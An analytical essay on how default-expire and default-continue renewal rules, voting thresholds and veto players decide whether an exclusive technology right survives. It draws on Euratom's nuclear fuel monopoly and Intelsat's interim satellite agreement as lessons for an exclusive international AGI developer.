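# Default-expire and default-continue rules for renewing exclusive technology rights

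## How the default and the voting threshold decide whether a right survives

An exclusive right legally permits one body to do something forbidden to everyone else. Governments have created such rights, or something close to them, over nuclear fuel, satellite communication and internet domain names. The founders of a right can decide in advance what happens if their successors make no decision. Under a default-expire rule, the right lapses at the end of its term unless a decision renews it. Under a default-continue rule, it continues unless a decision ends it. The founders also choose how many votes that decision needs, from a simple majority to unanimity. The default and the threshold together determine how much support the right needs to survive, so the same members with the same opinions can keep a right under one set of rules and lose it under another.

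Renewal rules matter for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks people can do, because several writers want states to entrust its development to a single international body. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) describes a strict version, in which the consortium would be the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI. Its member states would outlaw every other training run above a set amount of computing power. The paper suggests a limit of a trillion trillion arithmetic operations, which the consortium would be expected to lower as algorithms improved. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a working note from a research organisation, weighs the arguments for and against such a project and describes the version its author would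 prefer. An exclusive AGI developer would need rules for ending its monopoly. If the right lapses too easily, a brief dispute among members could restart the race they meant to prevent. Members who come to distrust the developer may be unable to stop it if the right lasts too easily. Published proposals divide the votes in different ways.

The reversion outcome is what happens if members take no decision. Under a default-continue rule, the right normally continues unchanged. Under a default-expire rule, the outcome depends on what the law provides after the right ends, which could be open competition, a narrower licence for the same holder, or a ban on the activity for everyone. The threshold is the share or number of votes needed to renew or terminate the right, and a supermajority is a threshold above one half, such as two-thirds. A veto player is a member whose consent is required for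 a decision to pass.

### The survival formula

Let *s* be the share of votes held by members who support the right, and *q* the share needed to pass a decision. Assume for now that everyone votes, so opponents hold the remaining 1 − *s*.

Under a default-expire rule, supporters have to assemble the votes, and the right survives when *s* is at least *q*. Under a default-continue rule, opponents have to assemble them. They end the right when 1 − *s* is at least *q*, so it survives when *s* is above 1 − *q*.

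Under any supermajority threshold *q*, when support lies between 1 − *q* and *q*, neither camp can reach the threshold and the default determines the outcome. With a two-thirds threshold, this covers all support between one-third and two-thirds; with three-quarters, it covers all support between one-quarter and three-quarters. The same formula applies when votes are weighted by population or money, with support *s* measured as a share of the weighted total. Under a two-thirds threshold, a single member with 35 per cent of the votes can then block renewal if the default is expiry, or block termination if the default is continuation.

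For a body of nine members with one vote each, the formula gives these results.

| Rule | Least support at which the right survives | The right ends once support falls to |
|---|---|---|
| Renewal needs all nine votes | 9 | 8 |
| Renewal needs six votes | 6 | 5 |
| Renewal needs five votes | 5 | 4 |
| Termination needs five votes | 5 | 4 |
| Termination needs six votes | 4 | 3 |
| Termination needs all nine votes | 1 | 0 |

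The same voting threshold can preserve or end a right, depending on the default. In a nine-member body with a six-vote threshold, a right with four or five supporters ends if six members must agree to renew it, but survives if six must agree to end it. If the vote must be unanimous, the default decides the outcome whenever members disagree. A single supporter can then preserve a right that continues by default by blocking the decision to end it, a power known as a reverse veto.

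The table also shows that drafters can write the same rule in two ways. Among nine members, requiring six votes to renew has the same effect as allowing any four members to terminate, because the right needs six supporters either way. In general, renewal by *k* votes out of *n* matches termination by *n* − *k* + 1. As long as everyone votes, the default and the threshold together set a single number, the least support at which the right survives. Saying that a right "needs two-thirds" therefore doesn't establish how secure it is without specifying whether the vote is to renew or to terminate. In bodies with an even number of members, the default also decides ties under majority rule. With ten members a majority is six, so a five–five split ends the right under default-expire and saves it under default-continue.

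### Why the default still matters under a simple majority

The default can affect the outcome even under a simple majority. The two five-vote rows of the table are identical only because a vote takes place, every member votes, and voting places no burden on members.

When a decision needs a majority of all members, abstentions can let the default decide whether a right survives. Suppose a nine-member body needs five votes to pass any motion, and four members support the right, two oppose it and three abstain. Under a default-expire rule, the motion to renew fails with four votes, and the right lapses although its supporters outnumber its opponents two to one. Under a default-continue rule, the motion to terminate fails with two votes, and the right continues. If two members instead support the right and four oppose it, the motion to terminate still fails by one vote, so under a default-continue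 rule the right survives although its opponents outnumber its supporters two to one.

Abstaining counts as opposition under default-expire and as support under default-continue. If a share *a* of members abstains, the right still needs *s* ≥ *q* to survive under default-expire, but only *s* + *a* > 1 − *q* under default-continue. With three abstentions among nine members and five votes needed, the default decides the outcome whenever the right has two, three or four supporters. Counting only votes cast would remove most of this effect, because four votes out of six would renew the right under either default.

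Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, calculates how absences raise the share of present members needed for an absolute majority. If a quarter of the members are away, a motion needs two-thirds of those present. If a third are away it needs three-quarters, and if half are away it needs all of them. In the nine-member example, a motion needs five of six votes when three members are away. The European Parliament must pass certain amendments by a majority of its whole membership, and its leaders moved floor votes to Wednesdays to raise attendance. Refusing to count votes has the same effect as absence. Governments of the French Fourth Republic sometimes announced that they would not count Communist votes in their favour, which made their own majorities harder to reach.

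Control of the agenda also matters, because a vote happens only if someone puts the motion. Under a default-continue rule, a chair who likes the right can preserve it by keeping termination off the agenda. An expiry date removes that option and lets a chair who dislikes the right end it by not holding a vote. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007), a legal study of American statutes that end unless Congress re-enacts them, finds that expiry dates shape what legislatures discuss. It cites a 1992 count in which about 56 per cent of congressional committee chairs faced significant constraints on their agendas because statutes were expiring.

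Votes also take time, bargaining and political credit. If five of the nine members would each gain 1 unit from ending the right, but organising the termination vote would take 8 units of effort between them, they will not hold the vote, and the right will continue even though a majority would rather end it. With an expiry date, the same five need only withhold their votes. But a right with an expiry date can also lapse despite majority support, because five members who would each gain 1 unit from renewal will not organise a renewal vote that takes 8. Both outcomes can occur even if no member is psychologically attached to the existing arrangement.

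Gersen separates the cost of enacting a measure from the cost of maintaining it, and judges it "almost certainly easier" to block a repeal than to pass a new law. He also points out that a short term saves effort before it ends, because opponents have little reason to campaign in the second year for the repeal of a measure that lapses after three. They sometimes do anyway. Congress gave the Bankruptcy Act of 1800 a five-year life and repealed it after three.

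### The power of whoever writes the proposal

Members usually accept or refuse terms that someone else has drafted, including how wide the right is and how long it runs. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modelled the power this gives the drafter, with American school budgets as a main example. A superintendent proposes a level of spending and residents vote yes or no. If they refuse, a fall-back level already fixed by law takes effect. Romer and Rosenthal call the drafter the agenda setter, and assume that the setter wants the largest budget that can pass, knows every voter's preferences and faces no rival proposal.

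The breadth of an exclusive right can be scored from 0 (no right) to 10, with the reversion outcome being the breadth that applies if a proposal fails. In this example, one member's vote decides the outcome. That member's ideal is 4, and the member likes an outcome less the further it is from 4. If the reversion outcome is 0, refusing a proposal leaves the member 4 steps from the ideal. A proposal of 8 is also 4 steps away, so the member will accept anything up to 8 (the model counts indifference as a yes), and a setter who wants a broad right will propose 8. If the reversion outcome is 3, refusing leaves the member only 1 step from the ideal, so the member will accept nothing above 5. If it is 4, no broader proposal can pass. The broadest right the setter can obtain is twice the member's ideal minus the reversion outcome, so it grows by one step for each step the reversion outcome falls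 further below the ideal.

A higher threshold works against the setter because it makes a member who prefers a narrower right decisive. Suppose the nine members have ideals of 0 through 8. If a proposal needs five votes and failure means 0, the setter needs the member whose ideal is 4, who will accept up to 8. If it needs six votes, the setter also needs the member whose ideal is 3, who will accept only up to 6. If six votes are needed and failure means 3, that member already has their ideal outcome, so no broader right can pass.

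Under a default-expire rule, members who want a modest monopoly may fear a free-for-all even more than they dislike a sweeping monopoly. The setter who drafts the renewal, possibly the holder itself, can then ask for a broad right. A default-continue rule protects these members only if the existing right is already modest. If it stands at 8 and the deciding member wants to cut it to 4, a setter who prefers 8 can keep it there by proposing nothing. An intermediate default, such as a narrower licence that takes effect when talks fail, weakens the setter more than a full lapse or a full continuation does.

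Romer and Rosenthal reached much the same conclusion about public spending. Congress was then considering a bill requiring agencies to justify every federal programme's budget from zero at least every five years, and they warned that it could strengthen the agencies it was meant to discipline. Overloaded committees would have to choose between the agency's figure and no funding, and they could not credibly threaten to end programmes that a majority wanted to keep. Romer and Rosenthal thought a fall-back above zero would control spending better.

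There is some evidence that people behave as the model predicts. Before 1987, an Oregon school district that lost its vote often fell back to little or no local levy. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed at least the previous year's spending in cash terms. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal compared the two periods in *The twilight of the setter* and found that the safety net made it much harder for setters to win approval for relatively large budgets. This is a good test because a law changed the reversion outcome, but it covers only one state and one kind of spending, and two of the three researchers had devised the theory.

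The 1978 model covers a single vote with full turnout and no uncertainty, and real renewals have none of these features. Romer and Rosenthal (1979), in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, later treated uncertain turnout and a setter who can exploit a sequence of elections. Members of an international body can also write a counter-proposal, which the voters in the model cannot. The model is best read as the extreme case, in which one party writes the proposal and the others can only accept or reject it. The point about reversion also holds in less extreme cases. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation*, an article on American statutes, concludes that renewal depends on the permanent policy underneath a temporary one, and on whether certain key legislators can accept that policy, rather than on the merits of the temporary policy.

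### Veto players

Some members count for more than their single vote because nothing can pass without them. Tsebelis defines veto players as individual or collective decision-makers whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. In the United States they are the House, the Senate and the president, leaving aside the two-thirds majorities that can override the president. Political scientists call the set of outcomes that every veto player prefers to the status quo the winset, and if it is empty, the status quo cannot change.

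On the same scale, if the status quo is 2, a member whose ideal is 5 accepts anything from 2 to 8, and a member whose ideal is 7 accepts anything from 2 upwards. If both are veto players, changes up to 8 can pass. If a third member, whose ideal is 4, also has a veto, the ceiling drops to 6. If the third member's ideal were 6, between the other two, the range would stay the same. Tsebelis says that the others have "absorbed" such a player. If it were 1, nothing above 2 could pass. Adding a veto player can therefore shrink the set of possible changes or leave it the same, but never enlarge it. When the set shrinks, the setter has fewer broad proposals to choose from.

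Absorption explains why a veto can have no effect for years and then suddenly matter. A French president must sign the government's ordinances, which are decrees on matters that would otherwise need a law. When the president and the parliamentary majority are on the same side, this requirement adds no obstacle. But when President Mitterrand, a Socialist, faced a right-wing majority, he refused to sign, and the majority had to pass the same measures through parliament as ordinary laws.

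A higher voting threshold also shrinks the winset. Under unanimity every member is a veto player, but under a five-vote rule no single member is, unless five of them form a fixed bloc whose members must all agree before any of them votes. Tsebelis's example of a lowered threshold is the Single European Act of 1987, after which the member governments of what became the European Union stopped requiring unanimity on many questions. He links the change to hundreds of new laws and the completion of the single market within five years. The governments that accepted majority voting also wanted the single market, so the voting rule is unlikely to be the only cause.

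A veto protects the reversion outcome, which is whatever happens when members fail to agree, so the term "status quo" is misleading for a right with an expiry date. Adding a member with a veto makes a default-expire right more likely to lapse and a default-continue right more likely to continue, even if that member has the same opinion of the right in both cases.

The First U.S. Congress debated whether the Impost Act, a tax on imports, should expire on a fixed date. Some members thought an expiry date was unnecessary because a later Congress could repeal the act. Elbridge Gerry answered that without one, the president or a single house could keep the tax in force by blocking its repeal. James Madison's proposal to include an expiry date won.

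### Temporary and permanent measures

This debate bears on a larger claim about sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date. Gersen holds that temporary and permanent laws formally differ only in their default, but that this one difference has large effects on legislative politics. He starts with the case where only duration matters. If a law yields a benefit *v* each year, and people value next year's benefit at a fraction δ of this year's, a permanent law is worth *v*/(1 − δ). When δ is 0.9, that is 10*v*, compared with about 6.5*v* for a law that is certain to end after ten years. But legislatures can renew temporary laws and repeal permanent ones, so Gersen sees no necessary link between the default and how long a law lasts.

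The nine-member table supports his claim about duration. A right with seven steady supporters survives under every rule except unanimous renewal, and could last through any number of renewal dates. A right with two supporters ends under every rule except unanimous termination. The default determines how long a right lasts only when support is in the middle.

The two five-vote rows do not support his stronger claim, that the default changes outcomes by itself. The claim holds when a vote requires a supermajority, a member abstains, a chair controls the agenda or campaigning is costly, and all of these conditions occur in Congress. A bill must pass two houses and a president, and a minority in the Senate can hold it up unless three-fifths of the senators vote to proceed. Gersen's evidence on what happens at expiry is mixed, and he calls it anecdotal. After a three-month extension, Congress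 renewed most of the expiring parts of the USA PATRIOT Act, the security law it had passed after the attacks of September 2001. It let the 1994 ban on certain assault weapons expire after ten years despite proposals to keep it. It also extended a tax credit for hiring, and eventually made it permanent, despite extensive evidence that the credit had little or no effect on hiring.

Gersen's second argument for temporary measures is that they make legislators reconsider them once they know more. Alexander Hamilton used a version of this argument to defend the constitutional two-year limit on army funding, which would make legislators vote on the army in front of their constituents at least that often. Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, disagrees, arguing that sunset provisions do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. The tax credit supports her view, and Gersen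 concedes that legislators may ignore what they learn.

*The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, by Quandt, summarises a statistical study of American states that he published with a co-author in 2025. Expiry dates helped only where legislators might really let a measure lapse and where renewal took a deliberate choice; elsewhere they became symbolic deadlines. Sunsets that applied to whole agencies were associated with the most consistent gains, though the size and durability of those gains varied a good deal between states. Quandt is chief economist at the Cicero Institute, a think tank, and comparisons between states cannot fully separate the effect of a sunset law from whatever led a state to adopt it. Those conditions for a useful expiry date are hard to meet when the measure is an exclusive right over a dangerous technology. If every member fears what would happen without renewal, they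 will not let the right lapse. The expiry date then does little to discipline the holder, and whoever drafts the renewal can use the members' fear to widen the terms.

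## Euratom's exclusive right over nuclear fuel and its seven-year check

The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) has held an exclusive right over the supply of nuclear fuel since its founding treaty took effect on 1 January 1958. Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands concluded the treaty for an unlimited period but put a seven-year check on its fuel chapter. After seven years their governments could confirm the chapter; otherwise they were supposed to write a new one. They did neither, and the treaty had no default for that case, so the European Court of Justice had to supply one.

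### The Supply Agency's monopoly

Euratom's founders expected uranium to be scarce. The Suez crisis of 1956 had exposed the weakness of Europe's oil supply, prospectors had found little uranium, and the United States dominated the young nuclear industry. In its *Proposal for a Council Decision adopting new provisions relating to Chapter VI* (1982), the European Commission called the founders' solution "a veritable European monopoly".

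Article 52 of the treaty gave this monopoly to a new Supply Agency, supervised by the Commission. The Agency has an option on ores, source materials such as natural uranium, and special fissile materials (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium) produced in the Community, so producers must offer them to the Agency. It also has the exclusive right to conclude supply contracts for these materials, from inside or outside the Community. An electricity company that wanted Canadian uranium could not sign the contract alone. The Agency had to match orders with the available supply and share out the material if there was too little, so that all users had equal access.

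The Agency began work in June 1960, and within a year almost every nuclear material was in surplus, not short as expected. *Problems Connected with the Creation of Euratom*, which Mathijsen wrote in 1961 when he was a legal adviser to Euratom, describes the simplified procedure that followed. Buyers and sellers negotiate directly, under general conditions set by the Agency, and send it the contract. If the Agency does not object within eight days, the contract counts as one that the Agency concluded. The rules for the monopoly as a whole had no equivalent provision on what silence meant.

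### Two options and no default

Article 76 lets the Council, made up of ministers from the member governments, amend the fuel chapter at any time. The Commission must propose the amendment, and the Council must consult the Community's parliamentary assembly and then approve it unanimously. The article's second paragraph contains the seven-year check, under which the Council "may confirm these provisions in their entirety" seven years after the treaty took effect. If it does not, new provisions "shall be adopted" by the same procedure.

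Article 76 sets no voting threshold for confirmation. The Commission held that a simple majority, four of the six members, was enough. New provisions needed all six. The article has no rule for what applies if the Council neither confirms nor replaces the chapter, and the survival formula cannot give a result without one.

| Members who want to keep the chapter | If it lapses by default | If it continues by default |
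|---|---|---|
| Four to six | They can confirm it | They can confirm it, and it continues even if they do not vote |
| One to three | It ends | It continues, because they can block any replacement |
| None | It ends, and new rules need six votes | It continues until six members agree on new rules |

If one, two or three of the six members support the chapter, the monopoly's survival depends on the default rule, which is missing. If none supports it, the members may still disagree about a replacement. They could then be left with rules that none of them wants, or with no common rules even though all six want some.

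### France stops using the Agency

On 28 November 1964, about a month before the seven years ended, the Commission proposed amending the chapter instead of asking the Council to confirm it. The amendments would have dropped the Agency's option unless the Council restored it during a shortage. The Agency would have kept its exclusive right to conclude contracts, but the Commission would have suspended that right in normal times. At the same meeting, France's representative warned that the legal position would become uncertain on 1 January 1965 unless the Council confirmed the whole chapter first.

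The period ended on 31 December 1964 without a decision. The Council discussed the proposal in early 1965 but could not agree. According to Roemer's advice to the Court before it ruled (*Opinion of Mr advocate-general Roemer*, 1971), the French government told public and private companies in November 1965 that the chapter no longer applied.

The French Atomic Energy Commission, a state body, then traded without the Agency. It bought 3,555 kg of slightly enriched uranium from West Germany, plutonium from Canada, and 116 kg of plutonium from Italy's state electricity company. It sold about 2,000 kg of enriched uranium to Italy's nuclear energy committee. It also failed to tell the Agency about a deal to process South African uranium. The European Commission learned of these transactions mainly through inquiries in 1968, and it sued France in March 1971.

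In the meantime the chapter continued to operate elsewhere in the Community, and France did not break with it completely. Brush points out in *Permanence of Powers*, a 1973 commentary on the case, that France kept using the supply arrangements between the Agency and the United States. The Agency also signed the French body's contracts for American enriched uranium. Brush thought this conduct might have barred France from denying the Agency's authority, but the Court did not consider the point.

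### The arguments in Case 7/71

The Court of Justice's *Judgment of 14. 12. 1971 — Case 7/71* (1971) sets out both sides' arguments. France read "seven years after" as a deadline, and argued that the Council had to act by the end of 1964, or at most within a reasonable time afterwards, and that more than six years had passed. The Commission replied that the founders had wanted a trial of at least seven years, which an earlier decision would have cut short. The treaty's language versions did not settle the matter. According to Brush, Roemer found that the German and Dutch versions clearly ruled out a lapse on 1 January 1965, while the French and Italian ones were less clear.

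Each side also claimed that the founders' silence supported its case. France said that if the founders had wanted the old rules to outlast the seven years, they would have written that down. The Commission said they would have done the same if they had wanted the rules to lapse. These arguments cancel out, although the founders did know how to write an expiry date, since the same six states had limited their 1951 coal and steel treaty to fifty years.

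The Commission's argument from the voting thresholds was more inventive. If the chapter had lapsed, it said, confirming it would mean making new law, which needs unanimity. Since a simple majority could confirm the chapter, it must still have been in force when the Council voted. This works against the idea that the Council could confirm a lapsed chapter after the deadline, but it does little against the French view that the Council should have voted before the deadline. A simple majority could then have renewed rules that were still in force, as often happens with temporary laws.

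France also argued that the monopoly had lost its purpose because uranium was plentiful, the American Atomic Energy Commission was the only supplier of the enriched uranium that the Community bought from the United States, and the Agency's part in the contracts was a formality. The Community's Commission answered that joint buying gave Europe more bargaining power with a dominant seller. France thought a gap in the law would at least do some good by stopping the Agency from applying unsuitable rules and pushing the Council to write better ones. It accused several governments of preferring the delay because it spared them from planning their long-term supplies and left them free to confirm the chapter if a crisis came.

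Finally, France argued that it could not be at fault for disregarding rules whose validity was uncertain because of the Council's inaction. It cited a 1970 Court ruling against the Commission and said that the Commission should have sued the Council instead.

### The Court supplies a default

On 14 December 1971 the Court ruled that nobody may presume that treaty provisions have lapsed. The member states had created a Community of unlimited duration and transferred real powers to its permanent institutions. Those powers could return to the states only under an express provision, and Article 76 contained none. The Court read the article as a way to adapt the supply system, not to deprive the Community of it. A lapse without new rules would also break the continuity that the treaty required in common policy.

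The Court therefore held that the chapter stayed in force temporarily, until the Council either made it permanent or replaced it. It found that France had broken the treaty by contracting without the Agency. It rejected France's argument that the law was uncertain, because France could itself have brought a case over the Council's failure to act. The Court dismissed only a smaller complaint about annual reports on prospecting and uranium reserves, since the French reports contained useful information and the Commission had never asked for more.

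Brush considered the result clearly correct, partly for practical reasons. The Agency had signed many long-term supply contracts, and none of them provided for another party to take over if the Agency ceased to exist. Brush worked for the American Atomic Energy Commission, which sold the Community its enriched uranium, so he had ties to one party to those contracts. But the problem was real, and a lapse would have left companies that relied on the Agency with no designated successor to its contracts.

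### Confirmation and temporary continuation compared

France's strongest objection was that a vote to confirm the chapter would be pointless if the chapter continued without one. The Court rejected this in two sentences, reasoning that unconfirmed rules are only temporary and the Council can replace them at any time.

That distinction makes little practical difference. An unconfirmed chapter binds companies and governments just as a confirmed one does. Replacing it takes a unanimous vote, as does amending a confirmed chapter under the first paragraph of Article 76. The Commission argued that confirmation would rule out any later change, which would have made the distinction matter more. But the first paragraph makes no exception for a confirmed chapter, and the Court did not adopt the Commission's argument.

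One remaining difference is that the Council must adopt new provisions if it does not confirm the chapter, and a member state can take it to court for failing to do so. The Court weakened this duty by describing confirmation and amendment as powers the Council might choose not to use. Even if the Court had ruled against the Council, it could not have told six governments which new rules to agree on.

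France was therefore largely right about the effects, but that does not mean the chapter had lapsed. On the French reading, failing to confirm the chapter would have had the same effect as repealing it, and Article 76 does not provide for repeal either. The article's alternative to confirmation is a new set of rules. A single government could block those rules on either reading, which would preserve the Agency's monopoly on the Court's reading and each state's freedom to buy fuel alone on the French one.

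### More than sixty years of temporary rules

The Commission had put a simpler proposal to the Council in 1970, before the judgment, but it differed little in substance from the 1964 one. Ministers again disagreed about whether to abolish the Agency's commercial rights and, if so, when to restore them. They broke off the talks in 1973 to give Britain, Denmark and Ireland, which had just joined and each had a veto, time to learn the subject.

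In July 1979 France asked the Council to end both the option and the exclusive right. By December 1982 the Commission agreed that the monopoly should end. It reported that the exclusive right had largely become a system for supervising contracts that companies negotiated themselves, and that many practices broke the chapter's basic rule. France had argued much of this in 1971. The Commission proposed to keep the Agency as a source of market information and a safeguard for supplies. Companies would sign their own contracts and send copies within 15 days, and the Commission could fine those that broke the rules.

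That proposal failed too, although both sides in the 1971 case now wanted to end the monopoly. Handrlica's *The Splendid Durability of the Provisional* (2018) found that no attempt to use the treaty's simplified amendment clauses had succeeded since the 1960s. Early in this century, the Penelope proposal for reforming the European treaties would have deleted the fuel chapter as obsolete, but governments did not adopt that change. In February 2008 the Council gave the Agency new statutes, which the treaty allows by a qualified majority, but it did not change the exclusive right, which would have required a unanimous vote. EUR-Lex's *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016), the European Union's official text, still lists Article 52 as in force, and the temporary regime has lasted almost nine times as long as the trial period it followed.

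Handrlica goes further and writes that the Agency has never used its option or its exclusive right over imports, but this is too strong for the early decades. The Agency signed contracts for American enriched uranium, and the Commission said the monopoly gave the Community a legal basis for supply agreements with the United States, Canada and Australia. For natural uranium, though, the Agency's power was mostly limited to objecting to contracts others had made.

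The chapter became more important when the European Union tried to reduce its dependence on Russian fuel. The Agency's exclusive right covers material from outside the Community, and the Commission wrote in 1982 that the Agency could use this right to decide which countries the material came from. In its May 2025 roadmap for ending Russian energy imports, the Commission planned to restrict new contracts co-signed by the Agency for Russian uranium and other nuclear materials. If the Court had let the chapter lapse, the Council would first have needed a unanimous vote to recreate this control.

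The plan has moved slowly. On 23 July 2026, Commission spokesperson Anna-Kaisa Itkonen said that a proposal on Russian nuclear fuel would follow but needed time, and that some member states depend on that fuel, according to the Russian news agency Interfax in *В ЕК назвали "деликатным вопросом" отказ ЕС от российского ядерного топлива*. She was answering a question about a factory in Lingen, Germany, where a subsidiary of the French company Framatome plans to make Russian-design fuel assemblies with a subsidiary of Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company. German authorities had approved the project. According to Mukhina (2026), in *EU has never sanctioned Russia's nuclear sector*, the environmental group BUND is suing to have the permit revoked.

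The Agency's monopoly may not cover all the work at Lingen. Article 75 exempts some contracts for processing and shaping nuclear material, and the Commission reported in 1982 that it and several governments disagreed about how far this exemption goes.

### Writing the default down

The founders could have prevented the lawsuit by stating in Article 76 either that the chapter would remain in force until the Council confirmed or replaced it, or that it would end on a fixed date. They did neither, so judges had to choose almost seven years after the trial period ended, relying on the treaty's general aims and unlimited duration. Judges working with a treaty of limited duration might have chosen the opposite default. The Court could settle the dispute because all six states had accepted its authority. In an international body without such a court, each government could keep following its own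 reading, as France did until 1971. A draft treaty for an exclusive AGI developer has the same gap.

The voting thresholds caused a separate problem. Confirmation needed only four votes, but a low threshold helps only if enough members want to confirm. If two of the six members want to keep the monopoly, two want to suspend it in normal times, as the Commission proposed in 1964, and two want to abolish it, then suspension is the first or second choice of all six.

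If the chapter continues by default, the four members who want change have no reason to confirm it. They would vote to suspend the monopoly, but suspension needs six votes, so the two who want to keep it can block this. The monopoly then stays in full, and its supporters do not need to ask for a confirmation vote.

If the chapter lapses by default, the two members who favour suspension must choose between the full monopoly and no common rules. If they prefer the monopoly, they would vote with its two supporters, and the chapter would get the four votes it needs. A clear expiry date could thus have produced a decision, as France argued a gap in the law would. In this example, though, the decision would have been to keep the monopoly that France disliked.

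If four members had been able to adopt new provisions as well as confirm the old ones, the suspension could have passed under either default. But a majority could then also have changed the rules over a government's objection, which the founders had chosen to prevent. They could have avoided that conflict by agreeing on a fallback in 1957, when all six governments had to consent to the treaty anyway. If the treaty had suspended the monopoly whenever the Council failed to decide, the Agency could have monitored the market and resumed control in a shortage without another unanimous vote.

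## Intelsat's interim agreement on a single global satellite system, 1964 to 1973

Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, owned the first worldwide system of commercial communications satellites. Its founders signed interim agreements in Washington on 20 August 1964 and aimed to replace them with permanent ones by 1970. Unlike Euratom's founders, they wrote a rule for missing that date, which kept the interim terms in force until the permanent ones replaced them. The interim terms gave the United States most of the votes and put an American company in charge of the satellites. They lasted until February 1973, three years past the target, when the permanent agreements ended American control.

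### The price of early control

In early 1964 the United States was the only country that had developed and launched communications satellites. Congress had created the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat) in 1962 to set up a global system with other countries. Comsat was a private company, owned half by communications carriers and half by the public. The State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* (1964), a brief for talks in Rome with Canada and the European governments, listed a single global system among U.S. aims. The department expected Europe to need at least several years before it could launch communications satellites on its own rockets.

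The paper judged that American bargaining power "may well be at its peak" in the system's early years. It predicted that European governments would want assurances about the final organisation and might demand them as a condition of letting Comsat manage the interim system.

The Europeans strengthened their position by negotiating together, although Comsat wanted to deal with each country separately. *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser (Chayes) to the Under Secretary of State* reported in March 1964 that Comsat might have realised that separate talks were impossible. In *Interview with Richard Colino* (Seavey, 1985), Colino, a government official who later joined Comsat, said that some of the company's board members wanted to put off the agreements in June 1964. He said they gave way when Leo Welch, who led the company, threatened that he and its president would resign. Colino was not at the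 meeting and was repeating what he had heard.

### Votes weighted by investment

Her Majesty's Stationery Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) contains the agreement's full text and a list of 19 prospective members. Each member's quota was its percentage of both the costs and the votes on the governing committee. Comsat held the American quota of 61.0 per cent. Britain had 8.4 per cent, and France and West Germany had 6.1 per cent each.

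The negotiators based the quotas on estimates of international telephone traffic. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) adds that they counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres. This raised the American share, because the count then included calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. Soviet officials complained to an American delegation in Geneva in June 1964 that the method took little account of television. According to a telegram in the State Department's *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues*, the Americans replied that the country that had pioneered the technology would inevitably have the main influence in the early years.

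The committee had to seek unanimity. If that failed, it decided most questions by a majority of the votes cast. Comsat could supply that majority alone, but other members holding at least 8.5 per cent had to be present. For fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets, charges, large contracts and the type of satellite, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's votes by at least 12.5 percentage points, which meant 73.5 per cent at the original quotas. The other 18 members together held only 39 per cent, so none of these decisions could pass without Comsat.

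Comsat also needed 12.5 points of support from other members for these decisions. The European quotas added up to 30.5 per cent, and those of Australia, Canada and Japan to 8.5 per cent, so a proposal failed if Europe voted together against it. But on the type of satellite for basic global coverage, and on budgets, contracts and launches for the first phases of the system, the requirement fell to 8.5 points after sixty days without a decision. Comsat could then win with Australia, Canada and Japan alone, so a united Europe could delay these decisions but not block them.

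Countries that joined later could take a combined 17 per cent at most, and every existing quota shrank in proportion to make room. The American share started at 61.0 per cent, so it could fall no lower than 83 per cent of that, or about 50.6 per cent. Forethought gives the starting share as 60.1 per cent, which is probably a slip, because 83 per cent of 60.1 is below half and Forethought puts the minimum at 50.5 per cent.

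Comsat's position as manager was even more secure than its voting power. Article VIII named the company as manager without setting a term. The committee could give the company instructions but could not replace it.

### A date for talks but none for agreement

Article IX set a timetable for replacing the interim terms with permanent "definitive arrangements". The committee had to report on these within a year of the first global system becoming operational, and by 1 January 1969 at the latest. The United States then had to convene a conference within three months. Governments had to try to settle the arrangements as soon as they could, "with a view to their entry into force by 1st January 1970".

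Article XV created a default-continue rule by providing that the interim agreement "shall remain in effect until the entry into force of the definitive arrangements". The agreement set two earlier deadlines for action, but 1 January 1970 was only a target for the definitive arrangements, and nothing lapsed if governments missed it. Until those arrangements took effect, the United States would keep its votes and Comsat would continue to manage the system.

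The timetable did restrict the United States, the dominant member, in one way. Article IX fixed when the talks had to start, so the United States could not preserve the interim terms by refusing to discuss their replacement. The article also required the committee's report to represent all shades of opinion and to consider a permanent international organisation with its own staff. Whatever the conference decided, every party had to have a chance to help determine general policy.

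The interim agreement did not specify how many members had to accept the permanent arrangements before they could take effect. If all of them had to, any single government would have had a reverse veto, able to keep the interim terms in force by refusing to accept. English (1969), in *U.S. Delegation Papers for Committee II*, circulated a draft for the American delegation that rejected this reading and concluded that permanent terms could take effect without every existing member, provided that those left out received a fair financial settlement. English was a Comsat lawyer, so the dominant member's own side was arguing against a rule that would have let it keep the interim terms by refusing to sign.

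Any government could also leave on three months' notice, but it would still have to pay its share of existing commitments. The remaining members would normally divide its quota in proportion to their own, so each departure would increase the American vote. Leaving made little sense for a country that could not yet launch satellites.

### Twenty-seven months of negotiation

The committee delivered its report in December 1968 and the conference opened in Washington on 24 February 1969, so both met their deadlines. Abbott Washburn, who led the American delegation from the end of 1969 and then chaired the whole conference, said in *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (Seavey 1985) that the delegation's first head had thought one meeting would be enough and that President Nixon had expected to finish by the end of 1969.

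A preparatory committee met three times that year to narrow down the proposals. In 1970 Japan and Australia put together a compromise, which a working group turned into a draft. Delegates settled the last points in May 1971. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) opened for signature on 20 August, exactly seven years after the interim agreement. Two-thirds of the members had signed by December 1972, and it took effect in February 1973. Governments kept joining the interim system in the meantime, and UK Parliament's treaty record, *Special Agreement concluded pursuant to Article II of the Agreement* (1964), shows some signing up in February and March 1970, after the date by which the founders had hoped to replace that system.

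By Washburn's count, Intelsat had 69 members when the talks began and 79 when they ended. Most of them had played no part in writing the 1964 terms. They wanted an international organisation, and many wanted that organisation's staff to take over from Comsat quickly. European governments wanted the right to set up satellites for their own region. Developing countries wanted more say in policy and purchasing.

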